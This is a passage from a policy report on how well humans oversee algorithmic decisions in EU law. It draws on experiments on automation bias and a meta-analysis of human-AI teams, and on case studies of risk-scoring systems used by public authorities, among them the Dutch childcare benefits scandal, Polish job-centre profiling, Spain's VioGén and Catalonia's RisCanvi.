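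The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) first summarised the study by reporting that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) instead stressed that they were just as likely to follow advice from a biased system as from a fair one. Both summaries fit the data, but taken alone, each would point lawmakers to a different remedy. Warning overseers not to trust advice too much will achieve little if they ignore it, whereas overseers who can't tell good advice from bad need help doing so.

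The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. The European Data Protection Supervisor had this problem in mind when it asked for overseers with fitting intentions. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override software, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

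The result is less surprising because the generic software predicted more accurately, so professionals would have earned more by following it and discriminating. Real employers and lenders may face the same temptation, which is why equality law does not let them choose whether to discriminate. But the experiment does not show how professionals would have behaved if someone had paid them to be fair.

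### Automation bias and selective reliance

The AI Act's article on oversight mentions only one psychological weakness by name, automation bias. Some experiments support this concern. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers calling for mandatory tests of oversight cite studies in which people failed to prevent discriminatory decisions in policing, medicine and criminal sentencing. But the professionals the Joint Research Centre studied mostly showed the opposite weakness, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

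Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily, more directly in the Netherlands. Their participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias should have led the first group to follow the prediction more often than the second, but the experiment found no such difference.

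Another experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. This is selective reliance, in which people accept advice that matches what they already believe and question advice that does not.

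Selective reliance is a more serious problem for fundamental rights than a general tendency to trust machines, which affects everyone about equally. An overseer who relies on scores selectively may carefully check a surprising result about a majority applicant but accept the same result without checking for a minority applicant, whom a biased system is more likely to have scored wrongly. Warning such an overseer about automation bias would not help much, since they can truthfully say that they often disagree with the software.

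Gaudeul and colleagues found a similar but less dramatic result. The professionals in their study followed the generic software more often when it shared their preferences, but those preferences influenced decisions about equally whether people had fair advice, biased advice or none. A recruiter who preferred men was more likely to choose men in all three groups. The researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair system as a neutral baseline and discriminate more precisely. They found no sign of this, nor any sign that fair advice made people rely less on their prejudices.

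### People and software together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone, and how well they performed together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI, which is the arrangement EU law is usually written for.

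The table shows the average effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
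| The same, when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

AI therefore helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Whether human review looks useful depends on the comparison. A company that gives its recruiters a scoring tool may be pleased that they now choose better than before. But the AI Act requires oversight to reduce the harm that the software would otherwise do, so the relevant comparison is with the software alone. The last two rows suggest that the result of that comparison depends on how good the overseer is at the task.

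Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and reached 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. But people alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and reached 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The researchers think this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This is only a hypothesis, but it supports the Dutch data protection authority's suggestion that organisations ask whether a reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm.

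In the meta-analysis, when the AI was the stronger partner, people working with it did 0.74 standard deviations better than people working alone, which was a larger gain than average. They did worse only in comparison with the AI working alone. A better model can therefore improve decisions even while making the human contribution negative. These figures do not support the inference that Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) draw from the meta-analysis in *Humanwashing*, that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes.

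The average is a poor guide to any particular system because the results varied widely between experiments, and almost none of that variation was due to chance differences in who took part. The researchers also knew whether people or the algorithm performed better only after measuring both, whereas an authority buying new software may not know whether it will outperform its own staff. The experiments measured performance, such as accuracy or quality. They did not measure whether the people affected had a hearing or faced discrimination, so they can't show that human review is worthless where the law requires it for those reasons.

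### When review removes more errors than it adds

A conscientious overseer can achieve little if she reverses correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that software makes 1,000 decisions about benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer reviews them all, correcting 30 of the wrong decisions but also reversing 27 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 70 old errors and 27 new ones, so her 57 changes have reduced the total number of errors from 100 to 97.

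She is not careless, since she reverses only 3% of the correct decisions. But there are nine times as many correct decisions as wrong ones, so a small rate of false alarms cancels out most of her work. In general, if W of N decisions are wrong, and the overseer corrects a share c of the wrong ones and reverses a share r of the correct ones, the number of errors after review is:

W(1 − c) + r(N − W)

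Review reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If 10% of the algorithm's decisions are wrong and she corrects 30% of those, review no longer reduces errors once she reverses more than 3.3% of the correct decisions.

The next table changes one thing at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| What changes | Wrong decisions she corrects | Correct decisions she reverses | Errors left |
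|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 27 | 97 |
| She notices twice as many errors | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| She makes a third as many false alarms | 30 | 9 | 79 |
| She reviews only 200 doubtful cases, which contain 60 of the errors | 18 | 4 | 86 |
| The software makes 50 errors instead of 100 | 15 | 29 | 64 |

The fourth row shows the most practical option. If the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, the reviewer checks only a fifth of all cases and leaves fewer errors than if she had reviewed everything, even though she is no better at spotting mistakes. She could also spend five times as long on each file, which might improve her judgement. But nobody looks at the other 800 cases, which still contain 40 errors, and the people affected by those errors would need some other way to get a review.

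In the last row, the authority buys better software and keeps the same overseer. Her involvement raises the number of errors from 50 to 64. As in the last row of the meta-analysis, better software leaves the overseer fewer mistakes to find and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn.

The total number of errors also doesn't show who gains or loses from a review. Wrongly refusing a benefit usually does more damage than wrongly granting one, so a review that leaves 97 errors could be well worth having if the 30 corrections all restore benefits and the 27 new errors all grant them. But suppose 25 of the 30 corrections help claimants from the majority, while 20 of the 27 new errors are refusals of claimants from a minority. The total still falls by three, so an authority that records only the total would report an improvement even though the review has made the system more discriminatory.

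### Explanations, training, time and design

Overseers need to notice more errors and raise fewer false alarms. The law relies mostly on information and training for this, and many developers add explanations to help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from adding explanations or from showing how confident the AI was. They suggest researchers pay less attention to both.

More recent experiments help explain why. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people saw an AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation written by a large language model. With the prediction alone, they relied on it noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations made them rely on it more, but much of the increase came when the prediction was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may be as convincing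 as one for a right answer. This matters more now that language models can produce such arguments for any decision at almost no cost.

People do not necessarily learn from experience either. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers report an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after receiving an explanation of how the algorithm worked and using it over several rounds.

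A narrower kind of explanation did better in a parole experiment by Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a graphic showing how ethnically biased the AI was. The researchers adapted real American criminal records so that Black and white men and women had the same criminal histories. The records therefore couldn't explain any difference in how participants treated these groups.

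With the graphic, participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But they were only marginally fairer than with the recommendation alone, so most of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had deliberately balanced. The bias figures also came from a random number generator, not a real model. The experiment therefore shows that a visible warning about bias can influence people, but not that it would protect anyone from a system that discriminates. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals followed the software even though it discriminated and the screen showed this. The two studies used different tasks and displays, so a better graphic might still help.

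Explanations may still be useful to the person affected. If a recruiter and an applicant both read that a career gap lowered the applicant's score, the recruiter may just find the score more convincing, while the applicant knows why she had the gap and has good reason to object.

Evidence on training is thinner. University of Washington researchers ran a hiring experiment in which some participants first took an implicit association test, meant to detect unconscious bias. Bias fell by 13%, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The researchers suggest that such tests might be useful in hiring training. But most of the bias remained, and the effect of a test taken immediately before the task is little evidence of how a course taken six months earlier would affect decisions. The experiment is therefore weak support for a legal duty that relies so heavily on trained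 overseers.

Time is even harder to assess, because none of these experiments varied how long people had. In the study of language model explanations, participants who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, without any meaningful gain in accuracy. Extra time may therefore achieve little if the overseer spends it reading the system's explanation. This may not apply to a reviewer who uses the time to phone the applicant, because participants in the experiment had no such option.

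*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer in that time and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline grades. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute something of their own, and discuss difficult cases with colleagues.

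The workshops had no comparison group, so they don't show that these preferences lead to better oversight. But the preferences fit the calculation above, in which concentrating on doubtful cases removed more errors than reviewing everything. The workshops also suggest that motivation depends partly on job design. Experienced caseworkers may well stop paying attention if their organisation makes them check someone else's output full-time.

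### Green's case against relying on oversight

If the remedies are this uncertain, requiring human oversight might do harm by making bad systems look safe. Green (2021) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, after surveying 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world, including the GDPR and the original proposal for the AI Act. By oversight he means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This includes a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, but not a public committee deciding whether courts should use the score at all.

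Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. He then argues that a legislature that would hesitate to let an algorithm decide on its own may agree if a human has the last word. The agency then adopts a system it might otherwise have rejected, and the developer and the agency can blame the official at the end of the process when something goes wrong.

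Wilson and colleagues call the resulting language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They advise asking what effect the person has, and what evidence there is of that effect, when an organisation mentions a human in the loop. Organisations have a commercial reason to humanwash, and Article 22 of the GDPR gives them a legal one too.

Green would still allow human oversight and government use of algorithms, but he wants institutions to decide first whether an algorithm belongs in the process. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that any planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves its staff's decisions. It would have to publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the task,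 the agency should not use it even with a human overseer. Under this scheme, Amsterdam would have needed public approval before using Smart Check to score live applications, though not necessarily from the Participation Council, whose advice the city set aside.

The legitimation argument is the more persuasive of the two steps because it doesn't require oversight always to fail, only that nobody checks whether it works. The claim about human ability is too sweeping, because the later meta-analysis found that people who were better than the AI at a task did improve on its results. Institutional approval also has weaknesses. A city council may understand the software no better than the caseworkers do, and a system that deserved approval may perform badly months later. Green also designed the procedure for public agencies. He thinks much of his analysis applies to private companies, but it is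 unclear who would democratically approve a hotel chain's screening tool.

### What people know that the software does not

One reply to Green is that people bring information that the software lacks. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied lending decisions, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. Gaudeul's interviewees were happy to let AI analyse data but thought they were better than it at assessing an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities.

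Professionals have an interest in saying that their judgement adds something to the software's, and their results in the experiment were no better than choosing at random. But the experiment could not test that claim, because the researchers deliberately gave people and software the same information to make the comparison fair. Nobody could call an applicant, ask about a gap in a CV or notice that an old debt had been paid. Overseers who have only the software's data are limited to the kind of task that software does best. Such experiments are therefore a good model of a recruiter who confirms scores on a screen, but not of a caseworker who visits a claimant.

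The tasks were artificial in other ways. Adding up numbers for five minutes is unlike a real job, and the professionals had only a few euros at stake. In real life, a wrong decision can lead to an applicant losing her home and a reviewer losing his reputation. These stakes might make reviewers more careful or more afraid to disagree with the software, but the experiments do not show which. Many participants in the meta-analysis were students or online workers, although the type of participant made no significant difference to the results.

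The software in most of these studies is also old. The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared before mid-2023, and the Joint Research Centre used a small statistical model trained on data from 528 people. Current systems are far more capable, so the AI probably outperforms its overseer more often now. Its mistakes may also be rarer and harder to spot. The AI in the hotel and bird experiments was wrong about a quarter of the time, which keeps people more alert than one error in 500 files would.

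Another reply is that oversight often fails because it is badly designed, and that organisations can design it better. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, a system designer might look for a decline in accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. People in the last two roles can look for patterns across cases. In hiring, for example, they could detect a higher refusal rate for Italians, which a recruiter comparing two applicants could not see. Many of the failures in the experiments involved people working alone on one case at a time, so this reply is reasonable, but it still needs testing.

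Walter (2023), a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, supports human oversight but argues that nobody should rely on it if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Green similarly demands evidence before use. The main difference is that Green also wants the public to approve the system after the evidence has been gathered.

A useful test would involve the organisation's own staff and realistic cases, and would let staff make the same inquiries they could make at work. It would compare the decisions of the software alone, the staff alone and the two together, and count errors separately for each group of people affected.

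The hardest part of measuring how well people supervise an algorithm is knowing the right answer in each case. An experimenter can count how many sums an applicant got right, but a welfare office knows whether a claim was fraudulent only if someone investigated it, and the software selects which claims to investigate. To find the errors among the claims it did not flag, the office would have to investigate a random sample of them, subjecting people to scrutiny without any reason to suspect them.

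## Studies of systems used by public authorities

Most evidence on officials who work with algorithms comes from case files, internal statistics and models that authorities disclosed under pressure. These records describe staff with real workloads, whose decisions deprived people of income, liberty or protection. The Dutch record is the fullest because the affair it documents brought down a government.

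### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. From about 2011 the authorities enforced this harshly. As Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains, a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution could lead the authorities to stop the benefit and reclaim everything paid so far, often tens of thousands of euros.

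*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, called this the "all or nothing" approach. The law had no hardship clause. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents, accepting the risk that some were law-abiding. The administrative courts upheld the approach until October 2019 and, according to the inquiry, were stricter than the law required.

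The risk classification model was one part of this system. From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency, then part of the tax authority, ran it every month before paying rent and childcare benefits. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, employees had built it from past applications that reviewers had judged correct or incorrect. It gave each application a risk score from 0 to 1, based on factors such as income, debts, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The average score was 0.05. Each month the agency sent reviewers as many of the highest-scoring applications as they could handle, so the score that led to a check depended partly on staffing.

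The reviewers had to check each selected application against the law and decide what the applicant should receive. The model made no decision about entitlement, so formally the human reviewers had full authority. But they knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection. This kept them from relying on the score, but they also couldn't tell whether the model had detected a likely mistake or only a low income and foreign nationality. New applicants waited for their money during the review, sometimes for months. People who already had a benefit kept receiving the old amount, but not the increase they had requested.

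The agency's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), is the best source on what the reviewers did. The model selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people. Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of these applications and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, so they did not simply assume that the model had flagged a real problem.

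The agency also compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 that had reached reviewers through other checks. It found no sign that reviewers were harsher on people the model had selected. Reviewers telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the model's files, compared with 83 of the others. But staff treated people poorly in both groups. In 221 of the model's childcare files, the parent had not fully answered a request for documents. The law required a reminder before the agency stopped the benefit, but staff sent a reminder in only 71 of these files. In the childcare comparison group, they sent 14 reminders in 197 such files.

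Of the 67 parents in the model's childcare sample who objected or asked for a revision, 46 succeeded. The researchers chose the sample by outcome, so that share may not hold for all the files. The 93,000 applications led to only about 3,700 objections.

The 60 to 70% figure does not by itself show that the model was good at finding errors, because a reviewer who stopped a benefit over an unanswered letter would record an incorrect application whether or not the family was entitled to the money. The agency then trained the model on the reviewed files, so harsh decisions could affect which families the model rated as risky. Over the years the agency also had reviewers assess some randomly chosen applications, which reduces bias in selection but does not correct for harsh rules.

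Staff also labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from repaying in instalments. They applied this label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases that the model had selected, nearly 12%, compared with less than 1% of the rent cases. Amnesty International reports that staff applied it by default to supposed fraudsters who owed more than €3,000, without checking their intent. A fixed threshold, which requires no AI, thus replaced the most important human judgement. Families lost jobs, homes and marriages, and some lost custody of their children.

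The fundamental rights at stake included non-discrimination and an effective remedy. Until October 2018, not having Dutch nationality raised a parent's risk score. The agency had added this indicator after a fraud involving Bulgarians, and because employees believed that foreigners made more mistakes. A second nationality did not change a Dutch citizen's score in this model, although Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), on a later parliamentary inquiry, lists dual nationality as a risk factor. In 2020, the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the finance minister.

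A second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), disclosed another indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which showed how long they had been in the country. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those selected. The ministry also admitted in the letter that the agency had shared the scores with fraud investigators, contrary to what it had told parliament four months earlier. Parents who asked which documents were missing often got no answer.

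The model did not cause most of the scandal. Some 44,000 people have received compensation, but the model had selected about 5,500 of the people later recognised as victims, so most came under suspicion in other ways. The model mainly affected who faced the harsh rules. It selected poor and non-Dutch families more often, and reviewers who might have softened the consequences applied the rules as they stood.

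Poor records have also made redress difficult. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the newspaper NRC's sources believe that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not really victims. The state compensated them because they seemed never to have received a letter that let them respond before losing the benefit, although its own records suggested that many had. The ministry says it can't tell how many without reassessing every file. The courts are still defining who else counts as harmed. According to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for damage to an affected parent's children in a ruling published in November 2026.

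### Profiling the unemployed in Poland and Austria

Unlike the Dutch reviewers, who received a file and no recommendation, Polish job centre staff received a result that they could accept or change. Between 2014 and 2019, all Polish job centres had to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on a computer-based interview. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 preset answers. The profile determined what help a person could apply for. According to HIIG, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third profile was for people furthest from the labour market and gave access to the fewest kinds of help.

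Staff accepted the automatic profile in 99.4% of cases. Niklas concludes in *Profiling the unemployed* that the automation resulted mainly from how people used the system, and only partly from its design. Fieldwork in the job centres supports this conclusion. Staff's trust in computers was only part of the explanation, because policy, work organisation, professional norms and the technology also affected how closely they supervised the program.

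The profiling mainly harmed people who could not get the training or subsidy they needed and could not find out why. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the law that introduced profiling gave them no right to learn how the program worked, contest its result or demand human intervention. This put both their access to an effective remedy and the protection of their personal data at risk. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the scoring rules. In 2018, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that the government had regulated the profiling by ministerial order instead of by statute, and the government abandoned the profiling in 2019.

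The Austrian employment service planned a similar system, but with a statistical model that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. Counsellors were to treat the result as a second opinion and could change it. The published version of the model lowered the estimate for women, and lowered it again for women with care duties but not for men with them. Critics called this discrimination and expected counsellors to defer to the model in practice. The Polish figure suggests that this expectation was reasonable.

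The service replied that the model only reflected the labour market. That may be true, but whether the system was fair also depends on what the service does with a low score. A low score could entitle a mother to more help, but Austria planned to concentrate expensive training on the middle group, so she could have lost a training place. The data protection authority stopped the system in 2020, before its national launch, and the dispute went to the courts. Because the system never went beyond a test run, no override rate exists.

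Estonia's employment service also profiles job seekers, but according to HECAT, a research project on such tools, its caseworkers receive training and keep full discretion. This is closer to what the AI Act requires. An account of the system's design can't show much about whether caseworkers use that discretion well.

### Risk scores for violence in Spain

Spanish police have used a program called VioGén since 2007 to estimate whether a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer it again. An officer completes a questionnaire, and the program assigns a risk level that determines how much protection she gets, from occasional calls to constant monitoring. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers kept the automatic level in about 95% of cases.

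Here the dangerous error is a score that is too low, and the rights at stake are life and security. In 2024 *The New York Times* described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The program had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These deaths are not enough to calculate how often a low score is wrong, because VioGén has scored hundreds of thousands of women and most of those with low scores were not killed. But these are the cases in which an officer's judgement should have mattered. Since January 2025 police have used VioGén 2, which drops the lowest risk level.

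Since 2009, Catalonia has used RisCanvi to estimate how likely prisoners are to reoffend violently, break the conditions of their release, or harm themselves or others in prison. Prison professionals interview the prisoner and enter the risk factors, and they can disagree with the resulting risk level. Judges may see the level when they decide on parole, so an error can keep a prisoner in prison for months longer or endanger someone outside. According to figures published in the Spanish press in 2021, staff changed the level in 3.2% of cases.

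The incentives in the two systems differ. A police officer who raises a woman's level creates work for colleagues, but nobody is likely to blame him for excessive caution. A prison psychologist who lowers a prisoner's level takes a personal risk, because if the prisoner reoffends, the file will show that she overruled the program. The overall rate of 3.2% combines changes in both directions, and for prisoners the number in each direction is probably the most important thing to know.

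### Who gets investigated for welfare fraud

Fraud scores usually select people for an official to investigate, as the Dutch childcare model did. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used one to check whether students who received the higher grant for living away from home actually lived away from home. It selected about 21,500 students between 2013 and 2022, according to DataGuidance's summary of the data protection authority's findings. The risk factors, such as a young age, came from "experience and common sense" and had no objective justification. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) found that students in vocational education and students from racialised groups were more likely to be selected.

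An inspector visited the student's home before DUO took away a grant, but even a scrupulous inspector could not have corrected discrimination in the choice of whom to visit. Suppose 5% of students cheat in each of two groups of 1,000. Inspectors visit 400 students in the first group and 100 in the second, and never make a mistake. They will catch 20 cheats and disturb 380 honest students in the first group, compared with five and 95 in the second. Every decision is correct, but the first group bears four times the burden, and the agency's records make that group appear to cheat more. The government has since apologised, repaid fines and compensated students, according to Delta's *Commission*.

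Outsiders can rarely test such a system, but reporters obtained the training data, model file and code for Rotterdam's welfare-fraud score. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes a score based on 315 variables, including people's mental health history, relationships and the languages they spoke. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Some variables recorded caseworkers' subjective impressions of clients, so a caseworker's prejudice could affect the score and reach a colleague as an apparently objective warning.

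In Sweden, reporters working with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* examined a model that selected parents for investigation when they claimed benefit for looking after a sick child. They found in 2024 that it wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background and people on low incomes more often than others. They could measure this because the social insurance agency had also investigated about 1,000 people chosen at random. In Denmark, Amnesty reported the same year that the benefits authority used up to 60 models, including one used to find claimants who were pretending to be single. The authority did not release the data needed to calculate who was wrongly flagged. The French family benefits fund has published the source code of its current score, but the code alone does not show how many innocent families the score selects.

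The most sweeping official criticism came in May 2026, when a subcommittee of the Dutch State Commission against Discrimination and Racism called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling and restrict any further use, as its member Sennay Ghebreab explains in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). The commission's final report repeated the demand, according to Cursor's *State Commission*. The commission prefers random checks, or inspections without prior filtering. Dutch News' *Discrimination test stays voluntary despite commission’s push* (2026) reports that the home affairs minister refused that same month to make the commission's discrimination self-test compulsory for public bodies, although parliament had asked for this.

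### What a low override rate can mean

| System | What the official could do | How often officials departed from the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare and rent model | Decide the benefit after the selection | No cut in 30–40% of files |
| Polish profiling | Accept or change the profile | 0.6% |
| Austrian employment model | Use the result as a second opinion | Unknown; test run only |
| VioGén | Accept or raise the risk level | About 5% |
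| RisCanvi | Accept or change the risk level | 3.2% |

A low override rate does not show how well staff catch a program's mistakes. Suppose staff change six profiles in every 1,000, a rate of 0.6%. The program may have made six mistakes, all of which they caught, or 200 mistakes, of which they missed 97%. Critics often cite the Polish, Spanish and Catalan figures as proof that the human role was symbolic. They may be right, but the figures could also be low because the programs made few mistakes.

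The Dutch model only selected parents for a check, so the Dutch figure is not really an override rate. Nobody could override the check itself, and by the time a reviewer could clear a parent, the parent had already waited. Override rates also miss influence that officials exert earlier. A Polish clerk who knew the scoring rules could help a client choose answers that led to a better profile, and the case would still be recorded as full agreement with the program.

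To tell whether officials accept results out of deference or because the results are accurate, an authority would need to know how often officials overrode results that later proved wrong. The job centre staff's low overall rate would be reassuring if they had changed 60% of the wrong profiles and 0.2% of the right ones, but if they had changed 0.6% of both, their interventions would be no better than chance. Each successful appeal identifies an error that an official let through, but people who appeal are not typical, and in the Dutch case about 96% of the selected applications led to no objection. A better method is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of closed cases again without seeing the score.

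Comparing a risk score with what happens later is not a fully reliable way to check it, because decisions based on the score affect the outcome. If police protect a woman rated high-risk and nobody attacks her, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked. A prisoner kept in prison because of a high score has no chance to show that the score was wrong.

Other data are easier to collect. Officials who use their judgement should disagree with the program more often in borderline cases and when it has obviously wrong information. If they disagree just as rarely in these cases as in others, they are probably deferring to it. If officials in one town override the program often and those in the next never do, even though their clients are similar, the software's accuracy can't explain the difference. A software fault that goes unnoticed for months also suggests that officials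 are not checking the output closely. Authorities should publish the direction of overrides, the groups they affect, the time staff have for each file, and whether managers discourage disagreement.

The available evidence from Poland suggests that job centre staff deferred to the system. An interview with preset answers is unlikely to place 99.4% of people correctly, and researchers who studied the job centres found organisational reasons for staff to accept the results. The evidence of deference is weaker for VioGén and RisCanvi because there is no sample of re-examined files. Trained professionals enter much of the information in both systems, so they may sometimes agree with a result because it matches the conclusion they had already reached.

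### The case for automation

The people who introduced these systems were often trying to fix problems in how officials made decisions. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* recounts that before profiling, Polish officials allocated help according to broad legal categories and their own discretion, which critics found opaque and uneven between regions. Someone could get training in one town while a person with the same history in another town did not. A program that applies the same rules everywhere removes that injustice, but it also repeats any mistake in the rules everywhere.

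The number of cases is also a strong argument for using a model. The Dutch benefits agency says it can't check all applications by hand, so it has to select some. Random selection treats everyone equally but finds less fraud. In Amsterdam, where around 3% of applications were fraudulent, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 fraudulent applications and 970 honest ones. A model that doubled the success rate would find the same 30 in 500 checks, sparing 500 honest applicants an investigation. This is a benefit provided that the 470 honest people still investigated do not all come from the same few neighbourhoods.

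Human decision-makers have a poor record too. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased, though in a different direction from the model. In the childcare scandal, officials chose the nationality indicator, set the €3,000 threshold and pursued groups of parents without a score. The files that reached Dutch reviewers by other routes had even fewer reminders than those that came from the model. Discrimination by software is also easier to prove than discrimination by people. Anyone with Rotterdam's model can change a single characteristic and see how the score changes, but nobody can test a caseworker's decision this way. This advantage depends on access, which most authorities in these cases gave late or not at all.

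The case for automation is strongest where the law already determines the answer. The Swedish municipality of Trelleborg has automated some social assistance decisions since 2016, using fixed rules to process applications. A claimant whose income is plainly below the limit gains little from waiting for an official to confirm it. But Biber notes that even there, neither the officials nor the developer satisfactorily explained how the system produced its decisions, and that a journalist needed a court ruling to establish that the public could see the code. The case is weaker for scores that predict dishonesty or violence, because no rule determines the right answer and a mistaken suspicion is itself harmful.

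### What EU law would reach

Under the AI Act, the Dutch risk model would have been high-risk, with no exemption, like Amsterdam's Smart Check. The agency would have had to examine the model's training data for bias. Its reviewers would have needed to understand and interpret the output, which people cannot do if they see neither the score nor the reason for it. The Act's list of high-risk uses also includes tools that estimate the risk that someone will become a victim of crime or reoffend, so VioGén and RisCanvi should fall under the same duties if they count as AI systems.

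Public authorities will also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use most high-risk systems. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if things go wrong, and they must notify the supervisory authority of the result. Such an assessment might have led DUO to notice that it had no evidence for its risk factors. But public authorities assess their own plans, so an agency that believes in "common sense" indicators could rely on the same belief in its assessment.

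Poland's program would probably fall outside the AI Act, because it only applied scoring rules that people had written. The GDPR would offer more protection. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a result that staff accept 99.4% of the time could itself count as the decision, and the Polish law lacked the safeguards that Article 22 would then require. Popescu Ljungholm points to a problem with how the two laws interact, which the legal scholar Claudio Sarra has analysed. The AI Act requires authorities to appoint a human overseer, and an authority can then cite that overseer as proof that its decisions are not solely automated. To rebut this, a claimant would need figures like the Polish ones, which neither law requires authorities to publish.

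Unequal selection is harder to address through human oversight, because each official sees only the people the software has chosen. Equality law and the duty to check data for bias are better suited to it, if an authority also investigates a random sample of people to compare with those the software chose. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act would have changed the rule that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small error. Even a trained reviewer with plenty of time and a full explanation of the score would have been instructed to apply that rule.

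## Complaint records from online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online platforms to record in a public database each decision to remove a post, limit its reach or suspend an account. They must also report how many people complained and how often the complaints succeeded. EU law does not require public authorities to publish similar figures on how often officials overrule their software. Platforms use software for much of their content moderation, and wrong decisions interfere with freedom of expression, which Article 11 of the EU Charter protects, and can cut off a seller's or performer's income.

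### From removal to appeal

In December 2025 a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude with blurred nipples, which Meta's rules permit. Article 17 of the DSA entitles the photographer to a clear and specific statement of reasons that cites the law or platform rule applied and discloses any use of automated means. Article 20 gives the photographer at least six months to complain to Facebook free of charge. If the complaint shows that the picture complied with the rules, Facebook must restore it without undue delay. Under Article 20(6), platforms must have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints and may not leave these decisions to software alone.

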